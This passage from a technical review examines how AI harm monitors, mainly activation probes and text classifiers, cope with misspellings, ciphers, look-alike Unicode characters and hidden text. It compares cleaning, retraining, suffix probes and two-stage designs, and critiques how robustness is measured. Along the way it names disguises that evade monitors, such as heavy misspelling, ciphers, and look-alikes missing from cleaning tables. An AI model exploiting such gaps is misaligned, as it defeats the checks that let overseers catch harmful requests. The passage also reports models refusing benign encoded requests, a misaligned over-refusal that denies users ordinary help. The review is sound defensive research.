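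### Harm, or the cipher itself?

Every encoded request in CIFR is harmful, because Youstra and colleagues deliberately left out harmless uses of the models that had learned a cipher. A probe could therefore score 100% on the encoded requests by treating every cipher as harmful. It could also learn to recognise the models, because the harmful training examples came from versions trained on ciphers and the benign ones from versions trained on ordinary skills.

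The probe probably learned more than this, since CIFR also contains harmful requests in plain text. The moderation tool wrongly flagged just 0.2% of benign prompts but scored only 66% to 79% on six of the seven groups of ordinary tasks, so most of its errors there must be missed harmful requests. The probe scored at least 99.6% on the same groups, so it evidently detected harm in plain text as well. But it could still have flagged every prompt written in cipher, harmful or not, and no result in CIFR rules that out.

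Flagging every cipher would catch many honest users on some services, because programmers routinely handle Base64 and people ask language models to solve puzzles. It would also be of little use against verse that hides a message, unless the monitor could tell that verse from other verse.

The experiment by He and colleagues is less exposed to this problem. They trained their probe only on plain text, so it could not have learned from that training to treat ciphers as harmful. It also ranked encoded conversations only slightly better than chance until the model could read them. Fine-tuning might still have shifted the activations of all encoded text towards the harmful side, regardless of its content. Encoded benign conversations would reveal such a shift. He and colleagues state that they applied each cipher to the user's text, which suggests that they encoded the benign conversations too,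 but they do not say so explicitly.

Zhang and colleagues show how much a test without such controls can miss. They studied refusals, not monitors, in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received 100 harmful and 100 benign requests on matching themes, first in plain text and then with look-alike letters, inside a message saying that the text was encoded. The models could read the altered text, recovering 88% to 98% of it. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

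| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, benign | Look-alike letters, harmful | Look-alike letters, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

The four models refused harmful requests in look-alike text at nearly the same rate. Llama-3.1-8B refused benign requests just as often, so its refusals no longer depended on whether the request was harmful. Qwen2.5-7B still distinguished harmful from benign requests fairly well.

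The altered letters were not always responsible for the refusals. When Zhang and colleagues put the announcement around plain, readable text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 83% of the benign requests, compared with 10% without it. Qwen2.5-7B refused 12%, hardly more than before, so in its case the altered letters were responsible. Results also varied with the alphabet. With mathematical bold letters, Llama-3.1-8B refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of benign ones. Because of these differences, it is risky to generalize about ciphers from one model or one encoding.

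A monitor that flagged everything unusual would produce the same misleading result on a test with only harmful requests in cipher. Such tests are common. Zhang and colleagues examined eleven papers about attacks that transform the input, and only one reported how often benign text transformed in the same way was flagged. In that paper, a safety judge wrongly flagged up to 40% of encoded benign prompts.

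### Models that decode without extra training

Fine-tuning makes it easy to compare a model before and after it learns a cipher, but most users can't fine-tune the model they talk to. For them, the relevant case is a model that learned the cipher in its original training. Such a model might represent the decoded meaning differently from one that was recently fine-tuned on thousands of examples of a single cipher.

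Verma and colleagues tested a probe in this situation, on Llama 3.3 70B without fine-tuning. The probe averaged the activations over all tokens at layer 57 and passed the result to a small network with two hidden layers. Its training data contained 8 of the 20 ciphers. Its accuracy across all 20 was 73.1%, compared with 24.7% for LlamaGuard 3, a widely used text classifier.

The average scores don't show whether the probe or the best text classifier, AegisGuard, could tell harmful ciphers from benign ones, because most of the test prompts are harmful. HarmBench's own classifier scored close to 0% on five of the seven test sets and about 50% on the other two, which is what a monitor that never raised an alarm would score if five sets were all harmful and two were balanced. On those sets, a monitor that always raised an alarm would average (5 × 100 + 2 × 50) / 7, or about 86%. That is higher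 than both the probe's 73.1% and AegisGuard's 83.2%. AegisGuard may have flagged nearly everything it couldn't read.

Verma and colleagues also compared the probe's accuracy in each language or cipher with the model's ability there, which they measured by asking the model whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probe was generally more accurate where the model did better, as one would expect if the probe depends on what the model understands. But the probe was sometimes fairly accurate even where the model was close to guessing on the reviews. Either the model understood harmful requests better than film reviews, or the probe relied partly on something other than meaning.

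In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Verma and colleagues did transform the benign examples, placing both harmful and benign texts inside short computer programs, which Llama 3.3 70B can read without special training. A probe trained only on ordinary English was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. With fewer than five examples of the new form, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The initial failure matches CIFR's finding that plain-text training can fail on text the model can read. The rapid recovery is harder to interpret because the harmful texts were requests and the benign ones were online comments, which a probe could learn to separate by style.

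Zhang and colleagues attempted a more direct test. They trained a linear probe on plain text and applied it to encoded text in models that had no special training in the encodings. The probe seemed to work for 14 of 15 encodings when they compared its results with those for randomly shuffled labels. But only two of the 15 passed when they compared the results with the probe's results on encodings the models couldn't read, where any apparent success had to come from something other than decoded content.

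They withdrew another result after finding that they had trained a probe on plain versions of the same prompts they later tested it on in encoded form. The probe had learned to detect the individual prompts rather than the intended property. Their work therefore doesn't settle why a model might refuse harmful and benign encoded requests equally often. The model may have lost the information that distinguishes them, or it may still have that information but not use it. A probe could help only if the model still has the information.

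## What makes a monitor more robust to changes of spelling?

Developers can defend a monitor by cleaning the input text, training the monitor on altered examples, changing which positions a probe reads, or adding a second monitor. None of these defenses works against all five families of change.

### Cleaning the text

Unicode normalization is a standard cleaning procedure that gives equivalent pieces of text the same encoding. *Data interference* (2025) describes two types of equivalence in Unicode. Canonical equivalence covers different encodings of the same character, such as "Å" encoded as a single character or as an "A" followed by a separate ring. Compatibility equivalence covers variants of a character, such as the Fraktur letter "𝔗" for "T". NFC normalization merges only the first type, while NFKC merges both.

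Neither normalization form merges the Cyrillic "а" with the Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as different letters that look alike. *Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for checking transcriptions, notes that Unicode publishes two separate lists of such pairs. A cleaning program therefore needs a table of look-alikes as well as normalization.

Suppose someone writes "Teapot" with a Fraktur "T", a Cyrillic "а" and a zero-width space after the "p". In the table, ▯ marks the zero-width space.

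| Step | Result | What is still altered |
|---|---|---|
| Text as typed | 𝔗eаp▯ot | "T", "a" and the invisible character |
| NFKC normalization | Teаp▯ot | "a" and the invisible character |
| Removing invisible characters | Teаpot | "a" |
| Mapping look-alike letters | Teapot | Nothing |

These steps would not repair "Taepot" or "t3apot", which contain only ordinary letters and digits. They also have no effect on most ciphers.

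Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, compared normalization with mapping on a detector of machine-written text. Replacing 20% of the letters with look-alikes hid 41% of the machine-written texts from the detector. NFKC normalization left that figure at 41%, while mapping reduced it to 2%. The mapping table held common look-alikes, presumably including the ones in the test, so 2% is close to a best case. The detector also wrongly flagged 76.3% of formal human texts, so the result is better evidence about the cleaning steps than about how a good monitor would perform.

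A larger test, in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026), confirms that the benefit of cleaning is narrow. Cleaning the input to another detector of machine-written text helped with only two of twelve classes of alteration, look-alike letters and zero-width spaces. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives rose from 11.05% for look-alike letters and 1.12% for zero-width spaces to 96.98% for both, the same as on unaltered text, because cleaning had restored the original.

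### What cleaning can damage

The cleaning program that Mady and colleagues used also strips accents, removes every invisible formatting character and collapses repeated spaces. They tested it only on English, where this does little harm, although names such as "Zoë" lose their accents. In French, stripping accents turns both "pêcheur" (fisherman) and "pécheur" (sinner) into "pecheur". Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep some letters apart, and text that mixes Arabic or Hebrew with English may display in the wrong order without invisible marks.

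Mapping look-alikes can do more damage, such as turning the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English word "cop". Code and formulas are also at risk. Collapsing spaces destroys the indentation that Python depends on, and NFKC turns "x²" into "x2".

One remedy is to map letters only in words that mix alphabets, which would repair the disguised "Teapot" and leave "сор" alone. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) recommends separate rules for each script to protect legitimate multilingual text. However, a mixed-alphabet rule misses words made entirely of look-alikes.

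A text classifier can avoid most of this damage by reading a cleaned copy of the text while the model receives the original. A probe uses the model's activations, so cleaning affects it only if the model reads the cleaned text. The developer must either let the model answer the cleaned version, in which cleaning may have broken someone's code, or use extra compute to run the model on both versions.

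*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original text with the cleaned copy and raising an alert if cleaning removed invisible control characters. It also advises developers to make sure the monitor and the model handle Unicode the same way. Such an alert takes little compute, but it can't show that a request is harmful. Look-alike characters are widespread on social media, according to *Data interference*, and many alerts for them would therefore come from harmless text.

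### Decoding and rewriting

Encoded text also needs to be decoded. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes an input scanner for AI agents that make payments. The scanner caught instructions hidden with look-alike characters, zero-width characters and full-width letters, but it would need separate decoders for Base64 and for the encoding used in web addresses. Text encoded more than once, which the paper did not test, would need repeated decoding until nothing changes, with a new scan at every level. Decoders work only for encodings the developer anticipated, so they wouldn't help with a private cipher that a customer taught the model.

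A language model can repair typing errors and respellings that aren't listed in any table. Chai and colleagues' basic defence averages a detector's scores over several rewrites of a message. Their full version uses several detectors and gives the scores different weights. A rewrite starts with less weight if the detectors score it differently, and a detector starts with less weight if its scores vary between rewrites of the same message. A small network then adjusts these weights.

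Chai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the chance of a correct decision, which rises with the number of rewrites as long as these keep the original meaning. More rewrites also take more computation. With five rewrites and three detectors, a language model has to write five texts for each message, and the detectors have to produce 18 scores.

### Training on altered text

A developer can also leave the input alone and train the monitor on altered examples. David and colleagues did this with the linear probe whose true-positive rate had fallen from 97.4% to 85.4% when messages contained about three typing errors. They used four kinds of edit near the end of training messages: a wrong letter in the last word, an added or missing full stop, a capital letter typed too early and a changed final punctuation mark. Each kind had a 50% chance of appearing, and every message had at least one.

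The retrained probe caught 93.84% of altered malicious messages, recovering about 70% of the loss in detection caused by the alterations. It also caught 97.54% of unaltered malicious messages, so retraining did not make it worse at detecting them. Retraining adds no computation when the monitor is in use, though the developer has to compute activations for the altered training messages.

The training edits included replacing a final full stop with a slash, but this edit alone still lowered the rate to 93.84%, as much as the full set of errors did. Unfamiliar combinations of errors therefore don't fully explain the remaining loss. A single linear layer at one position may be unable to filter out such a change completely.

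Youstra and colleagues added examples to a probe's training data one cipher at a time, starting with character codes, continuing with two letter-substitution ciphers and ending with messages hidden in verse. The first cipher raised accuracy by far the most, and accuracy was above 99% from the second onwards. They report only this order, so it's unclear whether character codes are an especially useful first example.

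Some of the gain may also come from the monitor treating every cipher as harmful, since CIFR has no harmless encoded examples. Adding harmless encoded examples would remove this shortcut. Cunningham and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on monitors that need little compute, started from about 70,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and altered them with ciphers, translations and other changes. Their description suggests they altered both halves. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's first monitors of this type, likewise combined altered training examples with large pools of benign text to limit false alarms.

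Cleaning the training data can undo the benefit of training on altered text. Mady and colleagues used data that included several altered versions of the same articles. Cleaning turned three kinds of altered version back into exact copies of the original, and standard deduplication then deleted them. This removed 35.4% of a sample of 1,892 texts. The table shows the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over all the alterations.

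| Training text | Text the detector receives in use | Caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Cleaned | 96.6 |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.5 |
| Original | Original | 93.8 |
| Cleaned | Original | 79.5 |

The rates of 11.05% for look-alikes and 1.12% for zero-width spaces before cleaning must come from a detector trained on cleaned text, because a detector that missed nearly everything in two of twelve classes could not catch 93.8% overall. A detector trained on the original data was fairly robust, and cleaning its input added about three points. Harm monitors would probably benefit from the same combination, but Mady and colleagues tested only detectors of machine-written text.

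### Reading more positions

A probe that reads only the last token depends heavily on what happens just before that token. David and colleagues compared it with four designs that read more of the message. One averages the activations at the last 16 tokens. The other three read the whole message and first pass each activation through a small network, which turns the activation at position *i* into a shorter vector *y*ᵢ. They differ in how they combine the *n* positions:

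average: score = (*v*·*y*₁ + … + *v*·*y*ₙ) / *n*

attention: score = *a*₁(*v*·*y*₁) + … + *a*ₙ(*v*·*y*ₙ)

maximum: score = the largest *v*·*y*ᵢ

Here *v* is a list of learned weights. In the attention design, *a*ᵢ is the share of attention that position *i* receives:

*a*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*y*ᵢ) / (exp(*q*·*y*₁) + … + exp(*q*·*y*ₙ))

The second list of weights, *q*, lets the probe give some positions more influence than others. The attention and maximum designs both use ten sets of weights and add up the results.

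David and colleagues trained all five probes on clean text and tested them on two patterns of errors. One was the set of about three edits, mostly near the end of the message. The other put a wrong letter in every second word, which is much worse than normal typing. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Probe design | A few edits, mostly near the end | A typing error in every second word |
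|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Average over the whole message | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention over the whole message | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Maximum over the whole message | −0.5 | −3.9 |

When a few edits are made near the end of the text, every design that reads more positions does far better than the one that reads only the last token. A more complex classifier at the last token lost 12.5 points, so the probe is weak because of the position it reads, not because it is linear. The last-token probe lost less when half the words contained errors than when there were only a few edits, probably because those few were concentrated around the last word and the final punctuation.

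Averaging a probe's scores across a message can offset a few typing errors but not many. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a harmful message has 20 positions that each score 1, that the probe flags a message when the average is above 0.5, and that a typing error lowers the score at its position to −3. With one error, the average is (19 − 3) / 20 = 0.8, and the probe still catches the message. With ten errors, the average is (10 − 30) / 20 = −1, and the probe misses it.

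The maximum is 1 in both cases because some positions are still undamaged. An attention probe can also tolerate the errors if it gives damaged positions less weight. If each undamaged position gets nine times the weight of a damaged one, the score with ten errors is (90 × 1 + 10 × (−3)) / 100 = 0.6, still above the threshold.

David and colleagues give essentially this explanation, but it can't be complete, because the probe that averages the last 16 tokens also weights every position equally and lost only 4.5 points. That probe has no small network before the averaging, and such a network may exaggerate the effect of unfamiliar activations. The attention and maximum designs use a similar network and did well, so the large loss may require both the network and equal weights. Testing a purely linear average over the whole message would help separate the two effects. The differences between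 losses of 3.8, 3.9 and 4.5 points are too small to matter, given how much the results varied between repetitions.

### The trade-off in long prompts

A design chosen for its resistance to typing errors can perform poorly on long prompts. When a short harmful request sits inside a very long prompt, averaging the scores of all tokens dilutes the request's effect, while taking the maximum lets any one harmless token cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues measured both problems with requests about cyberattacks in prompts of up to about a million tokens. They had trained the probes in this table only on short prompts.

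| Probe design | Long attacks missed (%) | Ordinary long prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Maximum | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Highest attention-weighted average over any ten tokens | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The attention probe handled dense typing errors well in the other experiment, but here it missed most of the long attacks. The last design lets a short passage stand out, but a single extreme token has less influence because the score covers ten neighbouring tokens. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their further experiments but did not test it on misspelled text. Errors in every second word would leave no undamaged window of ten tokens.

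Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked. The probe then missed only 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, but training was 22 times as expensive.

### Reading after the end of the message

A developer who wants to keep a probe that reads one position can move that position further from the errors. David and colleagues found that the disturbance a typing error causes in the activations fades to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Since the user's message has ended by then, they add a fixed text after it, which only the probe uses:

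1. The model reads the user's message and stores the intermediate results that later tokens will need, in what engineers call the key-value cache.
2. The system adds a suffix of about 30 tokens in a separate block, outside the user's message. The model reads the suffix using the stored results, so it doesn't have to read the message again.
3. The probe reads the activation at the suffix's last token.
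4. The system deletes the stored results for the suffix, and the model writes its reply as if the suffix had never been there.

David and colleagues trained a new linear probe at this position without any altered examples. It caught 98.65% of malicious messages with typing errors, compared with 93.84% for the probe they had trained on altered text. The loss from typing errors fell from 12 points to 0.6.

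Distance from the errors explains only part of the improvement. Placing the suffix in its own block roughly halved the remaining disturbance, compared with placing the same text inside the user's message. The probe also improved on clean messages, from 97.4% to 99.26%, which suggests that the position is better for detecting harm in general. The suffix instructs the model to reflect carefully on the message, although *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, Zenity Labs' own account of the work, calls the suffix content-free. This instruction may prompt the model to gather information about the message at the end of the suffix, but David and colleagues have not compared different wordings.

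The suffix takes little extra computation. On Llama-3.1-8B, it added less than 4 milliseconds when messages ran one at a time. With 32 messages at once, it added 71 milliseconds to a base of about 200 for the shortest messages, and 135 to a base of about 4,150 for the longest. It also needed 3.75 megabytes of memory per request. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) assumed an overhead of 3% for a different suffix probe, which asked whether the input contained harmful biological information, compared with 0.1% for a probe without a suffix. Zenity Labs points out that several probes could share one stored message and each add its own suffix.

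The benefit was much smaller on unfamiliar data. David and colleagues repeated the test on seven datasets they had left out of training. The suffix raised the average true-positive rate on clean text from 38.9% to 47.2%, but typing errors then lowered it by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 without the suffix. The probe still caught more of the misspelled messages with the suffix than without it, about 43% compared with 35%. The suffix improved the probe overall but did not make it less sensitive to spelling.

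The reported suffix results cover only messages with a few edits near the end. Errors in every second word might leave less information for the suffix to collect. Like any probe on the request, the suffix probe misses whatever the model decodes only while writing its reply.

### Passing doubtful cases to a second monitor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system from Anthropic that scores the reply as well as the request. Its first stage is a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which runs on every conversation. If the probe's score exceeds a fairly low threshold, a text classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the request and the reply together. The system then combines the two scores:

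final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The team ran this system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The 2025 paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives a simple formula for the cost of such an arrangement:

total cost = cost of stage 1 + *f* × cost of stage 2

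where *f* is the fraction of harmless requests that reach the second stage. With their illustrative costs of 0.1% of the main model's computation for a probe and 25% for a large classifier, and with *f* = 0.055, the total is 0.1 + 0.055 × 25, or about 1.5%.

The low first threshold should also help with changes of spelling. When David and colleagues let their last-token probe flag 5% of benign messages, typing errors lowered its true-positive rate only from 99.5% to 96.7%, a loss of 2.8 points instead of 12. That flag rate would be too high if the system refused every flagged request, but it is reasonable if a second monitor checks them.

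Two monitors work best together if they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 conversations from earlier attempts to get past Anthropic's safeguards, the probe and the text classifier agreed less in their scores than two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the classifier also worked better than combining the two text classifiers. The team chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

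The probe in this comparison read activations from every layer, and it did worse with fewer layers. For misspelled text, reading every layer also means the developer doesn't have to guess at which layer the model finishes repairing a word. But the team did not separate the results by type of alteration, so the results don't show how much reading every layer helps with misspellings.

### Spelling failures that two stages share

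The second stage can't catch a disguised request that the probe scores too low to pass on, and it can also cancel a correct detection by the probe. Suppose the final threshold is 0 and a disguised harmful request gets a probe score of 3 because the large model understands it. If the smaller model behind the text classifier can't understand it and gives a score of −4, the final score is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.15, and the request isn't flagged. The risk is greatest with ciphers and heavy misspelling, which larger models tend to understand better than smaller ones. Scoring the reply should help when the model answers in plain text, but not when the reply is also in cipher.

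Some weaknesses may come from the training data. The probe and the text classifiers in the comparison learned from the same kind of examples, so both may miss a disguise that the examples don't cover. The probe's training labels also came from another text classifier. If that classifier missed a harmful conversation because of its unusual spelling, the probe would have learned to treat the conversation as harmless. The team found that labels from the original data worked about as well, so the source of the labels may not matter much overall, but they didn't compare the two sets of labels on altered text specifically.

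The two stages could also fail together on a misspelling if their models use the same tokenizer. The tokenizer splits the misspelled word into the same pieces for both models, and a split that causes an error in one may cause an error in the other. Using a model from a different family for the second stage might reduce this risk.

### Which defences have faced an adaptive attacker?

Anthropic's monitors are the only defences discussed here that people have attacked adaptively. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on some 198,000 attempts against the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One method worked on more than five questions, and none worked on all eight. The table compares this system with its predecessors.

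| System | Computation (first system = 100) | Attempts | Methods that worked on more than five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors for request and reply | 100 | 695,000 | 13 |
| One text classifier for both | 150 | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 |

The newest system has the lowest rate of successful methods per attempt, but the counts are too small to rank the last two systems. At the rate for the two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 successful methods on average, with about a 48% chance of at most one. The saving in computation is much better established than the gain in robustness. The test also provides little evidence about misspelling in particular, because the team does not report how often people tried it, and a method that worked on only a few questions did not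 count.

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. One of their datasets has "adaptive" in its name, but its final version consists of harmful requests that a language model rewrote once each, as part of a story, without feedback from the monitor. Their chosen probe missed 42.5% of these rewritten requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%.

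Youstra and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks on their cipher-trained probe, and He and colleagues say their evaluation doesn't fully account for attackers who know about the probe. David and colleagues chose their typing errors in advance, both for the probe trained on altered text and for the suffix. Creanga and Dinu did use a program to search for word replacements that would lower their detector's score, and it found no useful replacement in 49 of 50 texts. But the search changed whole words, so it doesn't show whether someone could find look-alike characters missing from the cleaning table.

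## How should robustness to spelling be measured?

A monitor can pass a test on misspelled text for reasons that have little to do with spelling. For example, the score may barely change when the monitor misses harmful requests, or the test requests may be too similar to the training data.

### Counting misses

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its developer sets the monitor's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless requests. The table uses the catch rates David and colleagues measured for their last-token probe.

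| | Clean text | Text with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.9925 |
| Harmful requests caught | 97.4 | 85.4 |
| Harmful requests missed | 2.6 | 14.6 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |

Misses rise more than fivefold, while AUROC falls by about half a percentage point. Both AUROC values look nearly perfect, which hides part of the change. The number of pairs in which the probe ranks a harmless message above a harmful one rises from 2 to 7.5 per 1,000.

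AUROC also gives strict thresholds very little weight. It is the area under a curve that plots the catch rate against the false-positive rate, from 0% to 100%. False-positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the graph's width, so they can add at most 0.01 to the area. A monitor could catch nothing at any threshold that flags less than 1% of benign requests and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

A developer who reviewed only the flagged requests would probably not notice the change either, because they would not see the missed requests, and the share of flags that are correct falls only from about one in 104 on clean text to one in 118 on misspelled text.

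In their 2025 paper on monitors that need little compute, Cunningham and colleagues avoid ordinary AUROC for this reason. They use the logarithmic version that He and colleagues also used, in which false-positive rates from 0.1% to 1% count as much as those from 1% to 10%. They consider the catch rate at a single false-positive rate too noisy. With 1,000 benign test messages, for instance, a 1% threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores. But their measure can't be converted into a number of missed requests, so it makes sense to report the catch rate as well.

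The 85.4% in the table also depends on how David and colleagues set the threshold. They chose a new one for the misspelled messages so that the probe again flagged 1% of the benign ones. A real service would normally use the same threshold for everyone. Typing errors raised the scores of benign messages by 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered the scores of malicious messages by 0.053. With the original threshold, the probe would probably have flagged more than 1% of the misspelled benign messages and missed fewer than 14.6% of the malicious ones. A test should therefore also report both error rates at a threshold set on clean text.

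### Checking that the model can still read the request

A monitor's miss matters only if the model can act on the altered request. David and colleagues found the intent preserved in 94.6% of pairs, but that figure combines two levels of damage. Intent was preserved in 96% to 100% of pairs with a few edits per message, depending on the model and whether the requests were harmful, and in 84% to 98% with an error in every second word. Each kind of alteration therefore needs its own check that the intent is preserved, ideally on the same requests that the monitor scores.

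Understanding a request is also different from helping with it. In 27 of 294 harmful pairs, the typing errors changed whether the model refused. The model switched to refusing in 12 of these pairs and to complying in 15, and most of the switches to complying happened when every second word contained an error.

Kramár and colleagues use a stricter check for harmful requests that a language model has rewritten as stories. An attack succeeds only if the request gets past the monitor and a judge model finds the reply at least as harmful as the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. This excludes rewritten requests that have lost their harmful meaning.

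The same check would work for misspellings, but the version without safety training should also answer the misspelled request. If the ordinary model gives a harmless reply, it may have failed to read the request or may have read it and refused, and the other version's answer would help to distinguish the two.

### Finding out what caused a miss

Researchers also need to alter the benign test messages in the same way as the harmful ones, a control that most tests of encoded text lack. David and colleagues added typing errors to both kinds of message.

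But their probe results mix the effects of wrong letters and unusual splits. A test could separate the two by including correctly spelled words with unusual splits, like Tsuji and colleagues' "y" + "oung". Suppose a probe detects 97% of harmful requests with normal spelling and splits, 94% when only the splits are unusual, and 85% when the requests are misspelled. Unusual splits alone then lower detection by 3 percentage points, and the other 9 points come from the wrong letters or from their combination with the splits.

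Misspellings that don't change the number of tokens would provide another comparison. They wouldn't entirely remove the effect of tokenization, because the tokens themselves would still differ.

### Leaving out whole datasets

A probe that has learned to recognise its training datasets will do better on new examples from them than on examples from other datasets. Fomin therefore proposes training on all datasets but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for every dataset. The method was already established elsewhere in machine learning, but researchers had not adopted it for detecting malicious prompts. The table compares AUROCs on new examples from the training datasets with AUROCs on the left-out datasets.

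| Model | New examples from familiar datasets | Datasets left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four models look equally good on familiar datasets but differ by up to nine points on new ones. Results on individual datasets vary much more. On InjecAgent, a collection of hostile instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, the probe caught 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, and the best raised average accuracy by only 0.7 points.

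David and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 29 datasets. Changing the dataset, without adding typing errors, lowered AUROC from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe design. For the last-token probe, this drop was more than thirty times as large as the drop typing errors caused on familiar data. The estimate is rough because only seven of the datasets contain both harmful and benign messages, and results varied widely among those seven.

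Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. A probe that averages over the whole message had a mean AUROC of 0.844 within single datasets, but 0.747 when David and colleagues ranked the messages from all seven together. The same score evidently meant different things in different datasets. In an extreme case, all five designs wrongly flagged more than 97% of a collection of benign conversations about using software tools.

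A probe's weakness on new data can also make it look robust to typing errors. On the left-out datasets, typing errors lowered the average catch rate by only 1 to 7 points, depending on the design and the kind of error. But a probe that catches 5% of clean harmful messages can't lose more than 5 points. On datasets where the probes still worked well, typing errors lowered the catch rate about as much as they did on familiar data.

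Dividing each loss by the clean catch rate helps in comparing results across datasets. After a few edits near the end of each message, the last-token probe's catch rate on new data fell 3.5 points from 38.9%, a loss of 9% of what it had caught. On familiar data it fell 12 points from 97.4%, a loss of 12%. These relative losses are much closer together than the losses in points.

### Leaving out whole kinds of alteration

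The same reasoning applies to alterations. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 attempts to get past models' refusals, using 35 methods, including leetspeak. They trained probes to predict from a model's activations on the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. On new examples of methods seen in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for two others.

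Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. For four of the five models, average accuracy on the omitted method was between 41% and 64%, depending on the model and type of probe (guessing would give 50%). For the fifth, which had no explicit safety training, it was 74% to 79%. They conclude that what the probes learn is specific to families of methods.

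These probes predicted whether an attempt would succeed, not whether the request was harmful. A harm probe might carry over better to new methods because a request's topic stays the same under every method. The results are also accuracies at a fixed threshold, and accuracy can fall below 50% even when a probe still ranks the attempts fairly well.

Even so, the study suggests that a new pattern of typing errors is a weak test for a monitor trained on other typing errors. Training on typing errors and testing on look-alike characters would be more demanding. Cunningham and colleagues tested their monitors on both familiar and unfamiliar transformations, but their main results combine the two into one score, which can't show whether a monitor works on the unfamiliar ones.

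### What the Gemini study tested

Kramár and colleagues' Google DeepMind study of probes for Gemini tests more kinds of change in the data than most studies do. The harmful test sets contain short requests about cyberattacks, conversations that become malicious over several turns, very long prompts, and two kinds of disguised request. The benign sets contain ordinary prompts, very long prompts, and harmless questions about security that resemble attacks. The ordinary prompts used for training and for testing come from different Google products, and those used for testing are all about coding.

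The paper does not name spelling changes. Some of the disguised requests may contain altered characters, because the team made them by applying a list of known methods to the text of each request. The team gives adding a suffix as an example and reports a single miss rate for the whole list.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each monitor missed, both for these fixed methods and for requests that a language model rewrote as stories.

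| Monitor | Fixed methods | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probe chosen by the team | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Attention probe | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Linear average | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6 | 33.9 |

The chosen probe does better than both Gemini models on the fixed methods but worse than both on the stories. Using only the fixed test would therefore rank the monitors in the wrong order for the stories. The fixed test also has no harmless requests disguised by the same methods, so part of the probe's success could come from detecting the disguise rather than the harm.

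The stories are partly adaptive, because the team had used an automated search to improve the rewriting model's instructions, which raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. They also tried an attacker that learned after each attempt whether it had worked. With up to ten attempts, it did no better than simply repeating the first step. They calculated the success rate of plain repetition as

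1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ

where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and *T* is the number of attempts. If *p* is 5%, for example, 20 independent attempts succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A test that gives each request one random misspelling can therefore greatly underestimate what a persistent user could achieve, even one who learns nothing from failure.

Cunningham and colleagues give a similar warning about their results. Some of their test data came from systems that people had deliberately attacked, but the attackers didn't know about the new monitors or have access to them. The attackers had also targeted Claude 3.5 models, whereas the new monitors used Claude 3 models. Cunningham and colleagues think probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

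An adaptive test of spelling would let the attacker change a request after each decision by the monitor. Researchers would count only versions that the model can still use, and report how many attempts the attacker needed. Fomin notes that testing a monitor on datasets left out of its training doesn't replace an adaptive test, because it measures only how the monitor performs on data that nobody has designed to fool it.

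### Who bears the false alarms?

A monitor with an average false-positive rate of 1% can have a much higher rate for some users. Suppose a tenth of harmless requests come from people who write with many errors, in a dialect or in a second language. If the monitor flags 5% of these requests and 0.56% of the others, the average is still 1%, but half the false alarms come from this group.

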